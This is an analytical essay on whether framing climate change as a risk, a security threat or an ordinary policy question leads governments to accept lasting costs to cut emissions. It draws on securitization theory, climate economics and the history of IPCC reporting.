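# Climate change as a test of whether risk-management framings produce costly restraint

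## What is being tested, and the terms used

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth and the resulting changes in sea level, rainfall and extreme weather. Most of the present warming comes from greenhouse gases, mainly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. Slowing it means burning less of these fuels. Since they are profitable to sell and convenient to use, some people have to give up profit or convenience now for a benefit that arrives decades later and goes largely to others.

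Governments have usually described climate change as a risk. Scientists estimate how likely various harms are, and officials try to keep the odds tolerable through long-term policy. Less often, politicians and military planners have described it as a threat to survival. Nobody has settled whether the choice of description makes much difference to what follows. The climate record is one of the longest available for testing whether governments and publics accept lasting costs to reduce a danger when leaders present it as a risk to manage.

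### The climate treaties

Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The panel has scientists assess published research but does no research itself. Governments approve its summaries line by line.

In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. The parties agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone precautionary measures, and that those measures should be cost-effective. The convention set no binding limit on any country's emissions.

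The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions limits for industrialised countries only. Together, the limits were meant to bring those countries' emissions about 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, but its emissions were far above its target, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years. The shared goal is to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Countries are legally required to submit a pledge but not to achieve it. The pledges so far add up to smaller cuts than the goal needs, a shortfall known as the emissions gap.

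### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

The 1992 convention calls for acting before the science is certain and for doing so cost-effectively. Scholars of security keep these two ideas apart. The first belongs to the language of risk, while the second is the standard a finance ministry applies to any spending. The convention hardly uses the language of threat, such as emergency and survival.

The study of that last vocabulary goes back to the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver who began in the late 1980s to ask how an issue becomes a security issue. They called this process securitization. In the definition they published with Jaap de Wilde in 1998, which the review *'Securitization' revisited* counts among the most cited, a political actor takes an issue out of normal politics by using "a rhetoric of existential threat". An issue can be securitized regardless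 of how dangerous it really is. The thing the actor declares to be in danger, which may be a state, a group of people or the planet, is the referent object. The people the actor has to persuade are the audience, and until they agree there is only an attempt, which the school calls a securitizing move.

Researchers have struggled ever since to define what counts as agreement. *'Securitization' revisited* describes one attempt by the scholar Paul Roe, who distinguished moral support from a formal mandate. Tony Blair took Britain into Iraq in 2003 with Parliament's vote but without public support. A formal mandate alone may be enough for a war, but a limit on fuel use that has to last for decades probably needs moral support too, because a later parliament can undo it.

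Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, proposed riskification as a separate category for dangers that leaders treat as risks, though Heller had already used the word in 2002. He was disagreeing with writers who saw risk as simply the new form of security, with exceptional measures made permanent and extended to hypothetical harms. Corry argued that threat-based security deals with the direct causes of harm, whereas the politics of risk deals with the conditions that make harm possible. Riskification implies "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm" (Corry, quoted in Morsut and Engen, 2023, *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*). It leads to long-term precaution, while securitization leads to defence. In the case of climate change, governments following a threat logic would send soldiers or aid to a region where drought has set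 off fighting, and governments following a risk logic would try to prevent the warming.

The third approach is ordinary politics, in which an issue competes with others for money and attention. *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) uses education policy as its comparison. People care about schools and argue over them, but ministers rarely claim that the survival of the state depends on the outcome. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) compares the three approaches in a scheme adapted from *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023). The table below uses that scheme, with one invented sentence about a rising sea rewritten for each column.

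| | Securitization | Riskification | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker says is in danger | The survival of something valued | Something governable, under conditions that could lead to harm | No one's survival; the issue is measurable and open to adjustment |
| What action the speaker calls for | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
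| What acceptance justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution, including margins of safety | Giving up some of one good to get more of another |
| The sentence | "The sea will wipe out this country, and we must do whatever it takes to stop it now." | "Every further rise in the sea makes a disastrous flood more likely, so we should cut emissions early and build in a margin for error." | "The rising sea will cost our coastal towns money, and we have to weigh that against hospitals and lower taxes." |

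The difference between the last two columns matters a good deal for restraint. A politician who treats the rising sea as one budget item among many can drop a measure as soon as its cost exceeds its expected benefit, but one who treats it as a risk has a reason to keep the measure, because the damage might be worse than estimated.

von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann (2013), in *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?*, add further contrasts between threat and risk. A threat is near in time and someone can usually point to it, as Western governments once pointed to the Soviet Union; a risk is diffuse and may lie far off. Governments try to eliminate threats, but they can only reduce risks. Insurers sell cover against risks and have nothing to offer against destruction. The three researchers regard the two logics as endpoints of a continuum, and real speeches wander along it. They also count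 risk talk as a milder kind of securitization, which Corry expressly refuses to do. The definitions here follow Corry, since a test that compares risk with threat has to keep them apart.

Scholars also disagree about whether framing climate change as a risk favours cutting emissions at all. Corry expected riskification to produce "programmes for permanent changes aimed at reducing vulnerability" in the thing at risk, and Morsut and Engen list resilience, preparedness and adaptation as its usual tools. A place can do all of that and still sell oil. Stavanger, one of the four cities that Barquet and colleagues studied, plans for floods and heavy rain and is also the centre of Norway's petroleum industry. Von Lucke and colleagues, by contrast, associate threat language with short-term adaptation and risk language with long-term mitigation, meaning cuts in emissions. If Corry's account is nearer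 the truth, a country that manages climate risk well and emits as before has done roughly what he would expect of riskification. It would then be hard to say the framing had failed on its own terms, even though it had not produced restraint.

Many scholars prefer the calmer approaches on democratic grounds, because securitization shifts power to executives and security agencies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells extend this preference to AI, which they think governments should handle through risk management. Barquet and colleagues are less comfortable with treating problems as risks. In the four cities they studied, treating climate adaptation this way was technocratic and showed little urgency, and they think it took the politics out of the subject.

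### What counts as costly restraint

Costly restraint means forgoing or limiting a profitable activity at a real present cost, and keeping to the limit when people feel that cost. A government that leaves oil in the ground shows costly restraint only if the oil would have sold at a profit. A fuel tax that parliament repeals after the first winter of protests does not meet the definition, even though people paid it for a few months, because parliament did not keep it once they felt the cost.

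Stated targets are what people most often mistake for restraint. A target costs nothing when a minister announces it, and the costs of meeting it tend to come after that minister has left office. Canada's Kyoto commitment was binding under international law, but Canadian emissions still rose. Targets may lead to restraint later, for instance when a court or regulator enforces them, and in that case the enforced limit is the evidence of restraint.

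Adaptation costs real money. The Netherlands has a dedicated fund for flood protection and fresh water that secures about 1.25 billion euros a year until 2032, according to *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023). Dutch taxpayers pay for the fund and benefit from it, but no refinery or airline has to do less because of it. The Dutch also had strong reasons to hold back the water long before anyone worried about the climate. The fund is therefore good evidence that a society will pay to protect itself, but very weak evidence that it will limit a profitable activity for the sake of others.

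Other cuts happen because a cleaner technology became cheaper. If a power company closes a coal plant because gas or solar power now undercuts it, emissions fall and the company saves money. That is welcome, but it isn't restraint, because the company has given up nothing. To tell the difference, we can ask what the company would have done if nobody had worried about warming. If it would have closed the plant in the same year anyway, the closure is not evidence of restraint. If the plant closed because a carbon tax had made coal unprofitable, the tax was the restraint and the closure was its result.

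Public subsidies for solar panels when they were still expensive fall in between. Taxpayers and electricity customers paid for a distant benefit, but nobody had to stop doing anything. The subsidies are useful evidence of some willingness to pay, but they do not show that a government can tell a profitable industry to do less.

### What a fair test needs

Anyone who blames the risk framing for weak climate policy, or credits it for whatever policy exists, has to show that governments presented climate change mainly as a risk, how much restraint followed, how other framings fared, and how the risk framing could have produced the result.

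The evidence on how governments presented climate change is mixed. Some scholars hold that it has been a security issue for years, since it reached the agenda of the UN Security Council. The Copenhagen School's founders thought attempts to securitize environmental issues had failed, because no emergency measures followed. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) offers a way to partly reconcile these views. It argues that the apocalyptic images common in global climate debates rarely lead to exceptional measures and mostly help to advance a programme of risk management. If so, an alarming speech is poor evidence of a threat framing, and one has to look at what the speaker asks for.

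*Dutch national climate change adaptation policy* uses a rough method to distinguish risk language from threat language. It counts "probability", "resilience", "uncertainty" and "precaution" as signs of risk language, and "urgent", "existential", "emergency" and "survival" as signs of threat language. It also records which actors and policy tools each document favoured, and draws on 19 national policy documents and interviews with seven officials and experts. Flooding showed signs of riskification, but heat and drought did not, even under the same government. Rhinard and colleagues found that Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands treated adaptation in risk-oriented ways, though officials presented this as business as usual. Climate policy is therefore probably too broad for a single label. These findings concern adaptation, so they may not reflect how governments talked about cutting emissions.

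Counting uses of the word "risk" also has limits. *National security risks?*, a study of British security strategies from 1998 to 2011, found that the word became more prominent, but that some uses were mundane and others transformative, and that there was no dramatic break in how officials understood security. Von Lucke and colleagues point out that governments spoke of the "risk" of nuclear terrorism while defending Guantánamo and illegal kidnappings, which are exceptional measures.

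Measuring the restraint raises the problems already described and one more that is specific to securitization theory. If a researcher counts a case as securitized only when drastic measures followed, securitization will always appear to produce drastic measures, because every emergency speech that didn't lead to them will be excluded as a failed move. *'Securitization' revisited* mentions a proposal to use policy change as the indicator that securitization has happened. That may suit a historian of drug policy in Central Asia, but it would make a comparison of framings circular. A researcher can avoid this by classifying the framing from what leaders said and proposed, counting the attempts that failed, and only then looking at the results.

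Almost any policy looks weak next to the emission cuts that climate scientists recommend, so the comparison also has to be with something that could have happened. The question is whether the same country, facing the same costs, would have done more if its leaders had described warming as a threat to survival, or if they had treated it as an ordinary budget question. Nobody can observe that directly. The partial substitutes are countries that used different language, experiments that vary the wording of a message, and other dangers that governments handled differently.

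Threat language is usually expected to persuade people that their survival is at stake, so that they accept far-reaching and costly action to take fossil fuels out of the economy, even though they would otherwise oppose it. But von Lucke and colleagues raise the possibility that securitization is itself one reason why governments have not tackled the sources of climate change. Officials who see a threat to national territory concentrate on conflict and migration, respond with interventions and short-term adaptation, and treat emissions as outside their responsibility. Both mechanisms are plausible, and they predict opposite results from the same speech, so we could not tell which one was at work from a correlation between framing and policy alone.

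A poor outcome alone does not show that the risk framing is to blame, because weak climate policy has other strong and well-known explanations. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and receives a small share of the benefit. The losses fall on particular industries with the money to resist, while the gains are spread over billions of people, many of them not yet born. Any framing would have faced these obstacles, and the risk framing may have done better than its rivals would have. Likewise, a fall in emissions would not show that the framing worked if cheap solar panels caused the fall.

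The nature of the danger may also have influenced the choice of words. Climate change is slow, uncertain and without a clear enemy, which is why several scholars thought "risk" described it better than "threat". Those same features make people reluctant to pay to limit it. If slow and diffuse dangers tend to be both described as risks and met with weak policy, risk language and weak policy will appear together across many cases even if the language has no effect.

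## Theories of how framing a danger might change what governments will pay

Researchers make three competing predictions about how describing climate change as an emergency or as a risk affects policy. Security scholars mostly expect emergency language to bring faster action and more money, but also exceptional powers, rivalry between states and an early loss of interest. Supporters of risk language expect it to produce slower but lasting policy, while their critics expect trade-offs and delay. Many economists and political scientists think neither framing matters much compared with who pays and who gains.

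### Emergency language

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde disliked securitization, but Oels (2012), in *From ‘Securitization’ of Climate Change to ‘Climatization’ of the Security Field*, points out that their 1998 book concedes it can win support and resources for an issue in some circumstances. A leader who convinces people that their survival is at stake can answer objections about cost, since money is of no use to people who do not survive. But the leader can also answer objections that a measure is illegal or has skipped a vote in the same way. Oels gives the example of bank bail-outs, in which governments pushed huge sums of public money through parliament without due process. The Copenhagen School therefore preferred to return issues to normal politics, which it called desecuritization.

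Other scholars thought treating climate change as a security threat might be worth the drawbacks. Hans Günter Brauch expected successful securitization to justify costly measures to decarbonize the energy system, and to raise the public funds for them. Julia Trombetta described possible exceptional measures: emission targets imposed by the UN Security Council, military action against polluting factories, and surveillance of individuals' emissions. Oels found no sign of any of these by 2012.

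Trombetta also argued that this test was too demanding. She would call securitization successful whenever it led to policies that governments would probably not have adopted otherwise, and she credited it with helping the European Union agree on a target of 20 per cent renewable energy. But European governments were also worried about their gas and oil supplies, so it is hard to know how much the climate argument added. Rita Floyd argued that removing the security label can do harm if the issue then drops off the agenda. De Wilde describes securitization as a stronger form of politicization, and a neglected problem may need some politicization before anyone spends money on it.

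The American debate over treating environmental decline as a security threat began before most of the theory. In 1989 Jessica Tuchman Mathews, then at the World Resources Institute, called for a definition of national security that included environmental decline, because losing forests and soils could lead to economic and then political instability. The political scientist Daniel Deudney replied in 1990 with *The Case against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security*, and published a shorter version in 1991. He argued that environmental damage has little in common with military attack, which is deliberate, while pollution is mostly a side effect of farming, building and manufacturing. He also argued that armed forces are secretive and centralised, and citizens can leave the fighting to them, but protecting the environment requires almost everyone to change what they do.

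Deudney admitted that security thinking produces an enviable urgency and a willingness to make sacrifices, but he doubted that either would last, because "the patience of a mobilized populace is rarely long". He expected alarm and drowsiness to alternate without ever forming permanent habits. He also thought that people in a hurry choose badly, and cited the American response to the energy crisis of the 1970s, which included a failed synthetic fuels programme and complicated price controls. He also worried that nationalism would make international agreements harder to reach, since Americans who thought of pollution as a national threat might become angrier about deforestation in Brazil than about their own.

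*Reading Old Magazines* (2009), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security, judged that Mathews had won the argument because Congress and the executive increasingly required the military to take the environment into account. This is good evidence that the security label caught on. But Deudney's main objection was about what would happen after that, and military planning documents are not evidence that anyone burned less fuel.

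The political scientist Marc Levy added a simpler objection, reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*. Calling a problem a security threat draws attention to both the problem and the cost of solving it, which may make it harder to deal with. Emergencies also compete with one another. Oels thinks climate policy lost momentum after 2007 because negotiators postponed decisions to the 2009 Copenhagen conference, and the financial crisis took priority in the meantime.

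Deudney's prediction would be wrong if governments that used emergency language kept costly limits in place under ordinary law for many years after the alarm had faded, without turning against foreign polluters. The hope that emergency language brings speed and resources would be mistaken if the same governments had acted as fast and spent as much without it.

### Defending a way of life

McLaren and Corry (2023) argue in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!* that politicians can also present climate policy, rather than warming itself, as the danger. They start from societal security, an idea the Copenhagen School developed when European politicians were presenting immigration and European integration as threats to national identity. Here the thing under threat (the "referent object") is a group's identity rather than the state. McLaren and Corry think politicians in rich Western countries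 have begun to treat high-energy living as such an identity, threatened by climate protesters, migrants and steep emission cuts. The title echoes a line they trace to the first President Bush and the 1992 Rio summit, "the American way of life is not up for negotiation".

Identities normally change as people argue about them. Once a leader declares an identity to be in mortal danger, changing it begins to look like surrender. How people heat their homes, or how often they fly, then stops being an ordinary policy question. Governments still have to respond to warming, so they turn to measures that leave those habits alone. McLaren and Corry call such measures palliative when they treat symptoms, and promissory when they rely on technology that does not exist yet.

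The main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. It appeals to a government defending a way of life because it doesn't require people to drive less. Climate models suggest that it could lower temperatures quickly, but the carbon dioxide would stay in the air, the oceans would keep acidifying, and temperatures could jump if the spraying stopped abruptly.

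McLaren and Corry also explain why they do not expect emergency powers to cut emissions. After the September 2001 attacks, Western publics tolerated losing privacy and some freedom of movement. Strict emission cuts would affect many more everyday freedoms, including what people eat and drive. One country's emergency cuts would also do little to protect it from warming, and a country that forced others to close their power stations would look like an aggressor.

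McLaren and Corry point to laws against protest as evidence that the exceptional measures already exist. American state legislators proposed more than 30 bills to restrict protest in the first three months of 2021, many with direct support from the oil and gas industries. Britain's Public Order Act of 2023 made it an offence for protesters to attach themselves to objects or dig tunnels when this interferes with key infrastructure, including oil and gas facilities. These cases fit the argument, but McLaren and Corry chose them to illustrate it, and a government may punish people who block motorways simply because voters dislike traffic jams. They say they are describing a plausible future, not making a firm forecast.

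They also accept that Western states could in theory build an identity around care for the climate. If a government imposed fuel rationing by appealing to national identity, and the public complied, that would be evidence against the argument that securitizing a way of life protects it from change.

### Risk language

Corry held that the politics of risk has dangers as well as advantages. The likely advantage is that precaution lasts. It does not depend on the danger being close, so governments have no reason to abandon it after a quiet decade. Officials can build it into planning rules, budgets and regular reviews without exceptional powers, and a later government cannot end it by declaring an emergency over.

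The likely danger of a risk framing is the idea of a tolerable risk. If officials aim only to reduce a danger, someone has to decide how much of it to accept. Oels (2013), in *Rendering climate change governable by risk*, says traditional risk management decides this by weighing costs against benefits, using probabilities supplied by scientists. She contrasts this with two other approaches. Under contingency, governments assume that shocks will come and prepare people to cope with them. Under precaution, they try to prevent a catastrophe at any cost, even without scientific proof. The word "risk" can therefore apply to policies as different as insurance and pre-emptive war.

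In Oels's reading, traditional risk management dominated both mitigation and adaptation policy between 1988 and 2010. This version of risk management most invites postponement, because an official can always ask for another study or expect a cheaper technology in a few years, and each delay may be sensible on its own. *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions* raises the related worry that weighing the risks of solar geoengineering against the risks of warming is likely to encourage too much reliance on geoengineering. Risk language could then lead to the same palliative that McLaren and Corry fear from security language.

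*Conceptualising climate‐riskification for analysing climate security* (Odeyemi, 2021) responds to two common criticisms of Corry's framework. The first is that risk and threat overlap, so speakers may not be choosing between them. The second is that riskification may be counterproductive. Odeyemi examined the Security Council's climate debates and concluded that riskification had taken place there. Since the council exists to deal with threats to peace, this finding gives some support to the first criticism. It doesn't show whether riskification was counterproductive, because council speeches are not a measure of emissions.

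According to *Does risk based decision making present an epistemic trap*, thinking in terms of risk helps analysts but may not always be the right framework for settling political disagreements. Steig (2025), in *Governing the Climate in the Paris Era*, reports a growing literature arguing that the dominant definition of the climate problem narrows the available solutions and excludes transformative ones.

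The claim that risk framing produces durable policy would be wrong if governments dropped risk-based limits the first time fuel prices rose or a new party took office. If officials instead tightened the limits at review after review, even as the costs grew, the claim that risk framing produces postponement would be wrong.

### Nordhaus and Weitzman on how much to cut

Treating climate change as a risk does not settle how strict policy should be. William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, built a model called DICE that compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. Under the model, the world should cut emissions until avoiding another tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne would do. In his Nobel lecture, Nordhaus presented an optimal path with warming of about 3.5°C in 2100, far above the Paris goal. Even this path requires a rising carbon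 price across the world.

Much of the result depends on two inputs. The damage function is a formula that turns degrees of warming into lost economic output. In the 2016 version of DICE the percentage lost is 0.236 times the square of the warming, which gives about 2.1 per cent at 3°C and 8.5 per cent at 6°C. The discount rate is the annual rate at which the model shrinks the value of future losses. Economists usually build it up from a simple equation:

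discount rate = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is the extra weight given to people merely because they live earlier, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. Nordhaus's choices gave a rate of about 4.25 per cent a year. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government, which called for much faster cuts, used about 1.4 per cent. Preventing $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $1.60 today at Nordhaus's rate and about $25 at Stern's. Both economists weighed a risk against the cost of reducing it, but their values for preventing a distant loss differed about sixteenfold.

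Martin Weitzman objected to the focus on likely outcomes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he started from the fact that scientists cannot rule out a small chance of very high warming. If, as outcomes get worse, their probability falls more slowly than their harm rises, the extreme cases dominate the expected loss. Under his assumptions, that loss had no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

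In 2012 Weitzman proposed a damage function in which the world loses half its output at 6°C. At 3°C his function gives a loss of about 3 per cent, not far from Nordhaus's figure. If there is a 95 per cent chance of 3°C and a 5 per cent chance of 6°C, the expected loss is about 2.4 per cent of output under Nordhaus's function and about 5.3 per cent under Weitzman's. Nearly half of Weitzman's figure comes from the 6°C case. Nobody has observed a modern economy at 6°C of warming, so both functions are largely guesswork at that temperature.

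Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the dismal theorem holds only under limited conditions. Taken literally, the theorem would also justify almost unlimited spending on defence against asteroids or any other small risk of extinction. This objection does not refute Weitzman's less literal point that policy should serve partly as insurance against the worst cases.

Later economists used Nordhaus's own model to arrive at stricter limits on warming. Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues, in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020), updated the model's climate science and damage estimates and ran it with a range of expert views on how to weigh future generations. The optimal path was consistent with 2°C under about three-quarters of those views and with 1.5°C under about a third. A 2024 update by Lint Barrage and Nordhaus put the optimum below 3°C. Cost-benefit analysis can thus support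 or reject the Paris goal, depending on the inputs. Nordhaus's old optimum is also hard to blame for weak policy, because most governments charged far less for carbon than even he recommended.

### Who pays and who gains

The reason may be that the best level of emissions cuts for the world is higher than the best level for any single country. Suppose everyone agrees that cutting one tonne of carbon dioxide prevents $100 of damage worldwide, and that the cut costs $50. The world gains $50, but a country that would have suffered 10 per cent of the damage pays $50 to avoid $10 of it. If it considers only its own interest, it will limit itself to cuts that cost $10 a tonne or less. A speech about the danger would have to make the damage seem five times as large before the country would pay $50. For a country with 1 per cent of the damage, it would have to seem fifty times as large.

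A change of framing alone seems unlikely to make governments pay much more to cut emissions, though new evidence might. In a 2024 draft of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that one tonne of carbon dioxide causes $1,056 of damage worldwide. A country that bears a tenth of that damage would save itself more than $100 for each tonne it cut, so it would gain from any cut that cost less than that, even if no other country acted. Bilal and Känzig concluded that the United States is in this position. Their estimate is several times higher than most earlier ones, and economists have not settled whether it is right.

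Framing could also work by changing whose losses people care about. The country in the example would pay the $50 if it valued each dollar of damage abroad at about 44 cents. Macrosecuritization, which makes humanity the thing to be protected, might help in this way, although the political scientist Nathan Sears argues that rivalry between great powers tends to make it fail. National security language would more likely lead people to count only the damage at home.

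Countries can also agree to cut together. If ten countries like this one each cut a tonne, each pays $50 and receives $100. But any one of them could free-ride by leaving the agreement, saving its $50 and losing only $10 of benefit as long as the others kept cutting. Scott Barrett showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a treaty no outside authority can enforce will tend to have few members or achieve little, especially where full cooperation would bring the largest gains.

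The threat of catastrophe can remove the temptation to leave a treaty, but only under special conditions. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with a laboratory game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players paid into a common fund, and all of them lost money if the fund fell short of a threshold. Most groups paid enough when they knew the threshold, but groups usually fell short when they knew only the range in which it lay. Climate scientists can give only ranges for most dangerous thresholds, so an alarming description of the catastrophe may not be enough to keep countries in a treaty.

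In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger doubt that free-riding explains much of climate policy. If governments worried mainly about free riders, they would adjust their efforts to those of other countries. Aklin and Mildenberger find little evidence of this, and many governments went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States rejected it. In their view, the main conflict is between those who gain and those who lose from climate policy within each country.

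The same example shows why that conflict could persist even after a very successful change of framing. Suppose people now believe the damage is six times as large, so the country gains $60 from a cut that costs $50. If the whole cost falls on a coal region with 5 per cent of the population, and the benefit is spread evenly, the region pays $50 and gets back $3. It will fight the policy. The rest of the country could compensate the region and still have a net gain, but the region would have to trust future parliaments to keep paying.

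In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale divide the opposing sides in climate politics by what they own. Oil companies and coal plants lose value if governments cut emissions, and coastal homes lose value if they do not. As warming and climate policy both advance, more owners on each side risk losing everything they have. Both sides can then call the threat they face existential, and when people in coal regions do so, they come close to the defence of a way of life that McLaren and Corry describe.

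The view that interests matter far more than framing would be hard to defend if two governments with similar costs and industries described warming differently and, for that reason, kept to very different limits for years. It would also be hard to defend if the same coal region accepted an uncompensated loss under one description of the danger and refused it under another. A government's response when a large rival abandons its emissions cuts could help decide between Barrett's explanation, free-riding, and Aklin and Mildenberger's, domestic conflict. If the government soon abandons its own cuts, free-riding is the better explanation. If it keeps them until the coal region's party wins an election, domestic conflict probably matters more.

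## What the IPCC's reports say about risk, and what governments took from them

Governments get most of their agreed science on climate change from the IPCC, whose recent reports describe the problem largely in terms of risk. The First Assessment Report of 1990 instead forecast that without new policies the world would warm by about 0.3°C a decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. It grouped its findings under phrases such as "we are certain" and "we predict", and a companion volume covered the likely impacts on farms, forests, water and coasts.

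### From predictions to risk

The most quoted finding of the Second Assessment, in 1995, was that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". The volume on policy came closer to risk management, advising governments to choose a prudent strategy and adjust it as they learned more, instead of looking for the best policy for the next hundred years.

The Third Assessment of 2001 set out five "reasons for concern": harm to unique systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven spread of the harm, total damage worldwide, and abrupt large-scale changes such as the loss of an ice sheet. A diagram nicknamed the "burning embers" showed each reason as a bar that turned from white through yellow to red as temperature rose. The gradual colours showed danger growing with warming without marking a point where it became unacceptable.

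The IPCC made risk management explicit in its Fourth Assessment, which stated that responding to climate change "involves an iterative risk management process" covering both mitigation and adaptation (IPCC, 2007). It described risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its consequences, and said that risk managers need to know about unlikely but very damaging events as well as the most likely ones. The IPCC's *Topic 5* (2007), a draft from May of that year, had applied the phrase to decisions about "the appropriate level of adaptation and global mitigation over time". The approved sentence omits those words and refers to responses in general.

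The IPCC's 2012 special report on extreme events brought climate scientists together with disaster specialists, who had long argued that a storm becomes a disaster only where people are in its way and poorly protected. The report divided risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Earlier IPCC reports had counted the changing climate as part of a place's vulnerability, but the 2012 report used the word only for how easily people or ecosystems come to harm. The Fifth Assessment's volume on impacts, published in 2014, used this scheme throughout.

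In its Sixth Assessment, completed in 2023, the IPCC added the risks of climate policy itself to the risks of warming. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) called this a significant change, because the headline messages of earlier reports dealt mainly with the risks of warming. A policy may fail to achieve its aim, or it may do harm elsewhere, as when a plantation meant to absorb carbon takes over land that grew food.

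### One risk, step by step

The Sixth Assessment lists the flooding of low-lying coasts first among its eight groups of key risks, and this example shows how the parts of a risk combine.

In coastal flooding, the hazard is high water. The IPCC estimated that the sea would likely rise by 0.28 to 0.55 metres by 2100 if emissions fell very fast, and by 0.63 to 1.01 metres if they stayed very high. Exposure means the people and property within reach of the water. A rise of 0.75 metres would roughly double the number of people exposed to a flood of the kind expected once a century, even if the population did not grow. Vulnerability is how badly a flood would harm them. A family in an uninsured basement flat will lose far more in the same flood than one in a house on stilts.

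For example, suppose a city has a 1 per cent chance each year of a severe flood that would cause $10 billion of damage, an average loss of $100 million a year. The sea then rises until the chance is 5 per cent, and new building on the waterfront doubles the potential damage to $20 billion. The average loss is now $1 billion a year. A flood wall that prevented nine-tenths of the damage would bring it back to $100 million without any cut in emissions. The framework counts the wall as risk reduction, just as it would count a cut in emissions, so Stavanger's flood planning also counts, regardless of what Norway does with its oil.

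Authors then attach standard terms for how sure they are. Likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Authors can express confidence without giving a probability. They had only low confidence in projections of rapid ice-sheet collapse, for example, but warned that they could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

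How authors phrase a finding also affects how confident they can be in it. Reisinger and colleagues give the example of a claim that risks to some system become high at a particular temperature. Authors can usually be no more confident in that claim than they are that this much warming would change the local conditions behind the risk. But they may be highly confident in the vaguer claim that further warming will increase the risk.

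Risk management then becomes a cycle of assessing the risk, acting, monitoring and revising. The plan for protecting London and the Thames estuary from tidal floods works this way. The Environment Agency published a schedule of works in 2012 instead of building for the worst case at once, and has since tracked sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators. In 2023, after a review, it announced that defences upstream of the Thames Barrier would have to be raised by 2050, about 15 years earlier than first planned.

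The wall also creates risks, since it may fail or make people feel safe enough to build more homes behind it. Reisinger and colleagues use "risk" only for effects that might happen. If a higher wall is certain to block residents' view of the river, the lost view is a trade-off.

Countries follow a similar cycle under the Paris Agreement, making new pledges every five years after a joint review of progress. The Environment Agency can plan works for an estuary whose residents benefit from them, but no international body can make a country tighten its pledge when monitoring shows that emissions are too high.

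### Why the authors write this way

The panel's reports are meant to be "policy relevant but not policy prescriptive", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Risk suits this mandate because scientists can estimate how a danger changes with temperature and leave elected governments to decide how much of it to accept. Reisinger and colleagues write in their guidance that whether a risk is "manageable, intolerable or existential" is a value judgement. An author who follows this guidance can report that a country may become uninhabitable, but leaves others to make what the Copenhagen School calls the securitizing move, declaring that the world faces a threat to its survival.

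Governments also enforce the distinction between findings and prescriptions. Experts and governments review each report in three stages, and delegates then approve the summary line by line and by consensus. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *27th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-27)* (2007) describes this process in Valencia, where delegates approved the synthesis of the Fourth Assessment. The draft stated that mitigation was necessary because unmitigated warming would probably exceed the capacity of human and natural systems to adapt. The United States, Saudi Arabia and India wanted to delete "mitigation is necessary", while Germany and Norway wanted to keep it. Delegates deleted the phrase but kept the prediction about the limits of adaptation.

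Governments also fought over a sentence on the damage avoidable by limiting warming. The American delegation objected that the figure cited in the sentence did not show avoided impacts, while an author defended the idea as one of the assessment's fundamental new points. Governments reached no consensus, so they deleted the sentence over Germany's recorded opposition. The deletion was a loss, because a sentence linking emission cuts to avoided harm is about as close as a risk assessment can come to an argument for restraint.

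The delegates weakened some of the text, but they kept a sentence on the rising annual costs of warming. They also clarified the wording on the causes of rising carbon dioxide after Brazil and others pointed out that fossil fuels contributed about three times as much as changes in land use. Saudi Arabia obtained text saying that emission cuts might reduce the income of oil exporters. Governments were already arguing about the risks of responding to climate change thirteen years before Reisinger and colleagues wrote their guidance.

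Deep uncertainty is the other reason for using the language of risk. Scientists use the term when they cannot agree on a model or on how probable the outcomes are, as with the collapse of an ice sheet. A forecast is then of little use, but authors can still describe what might happen and how bad it would be. Reisinger and colleagues therefore require some account of how uncertain the harm is, but not numbers. In Valencia, India argued that findings of only medium confidence should be left out of the summary. Germany, Japan and Austria replied that policymakers needed to know about large-scale impacts even when confidence was lower.

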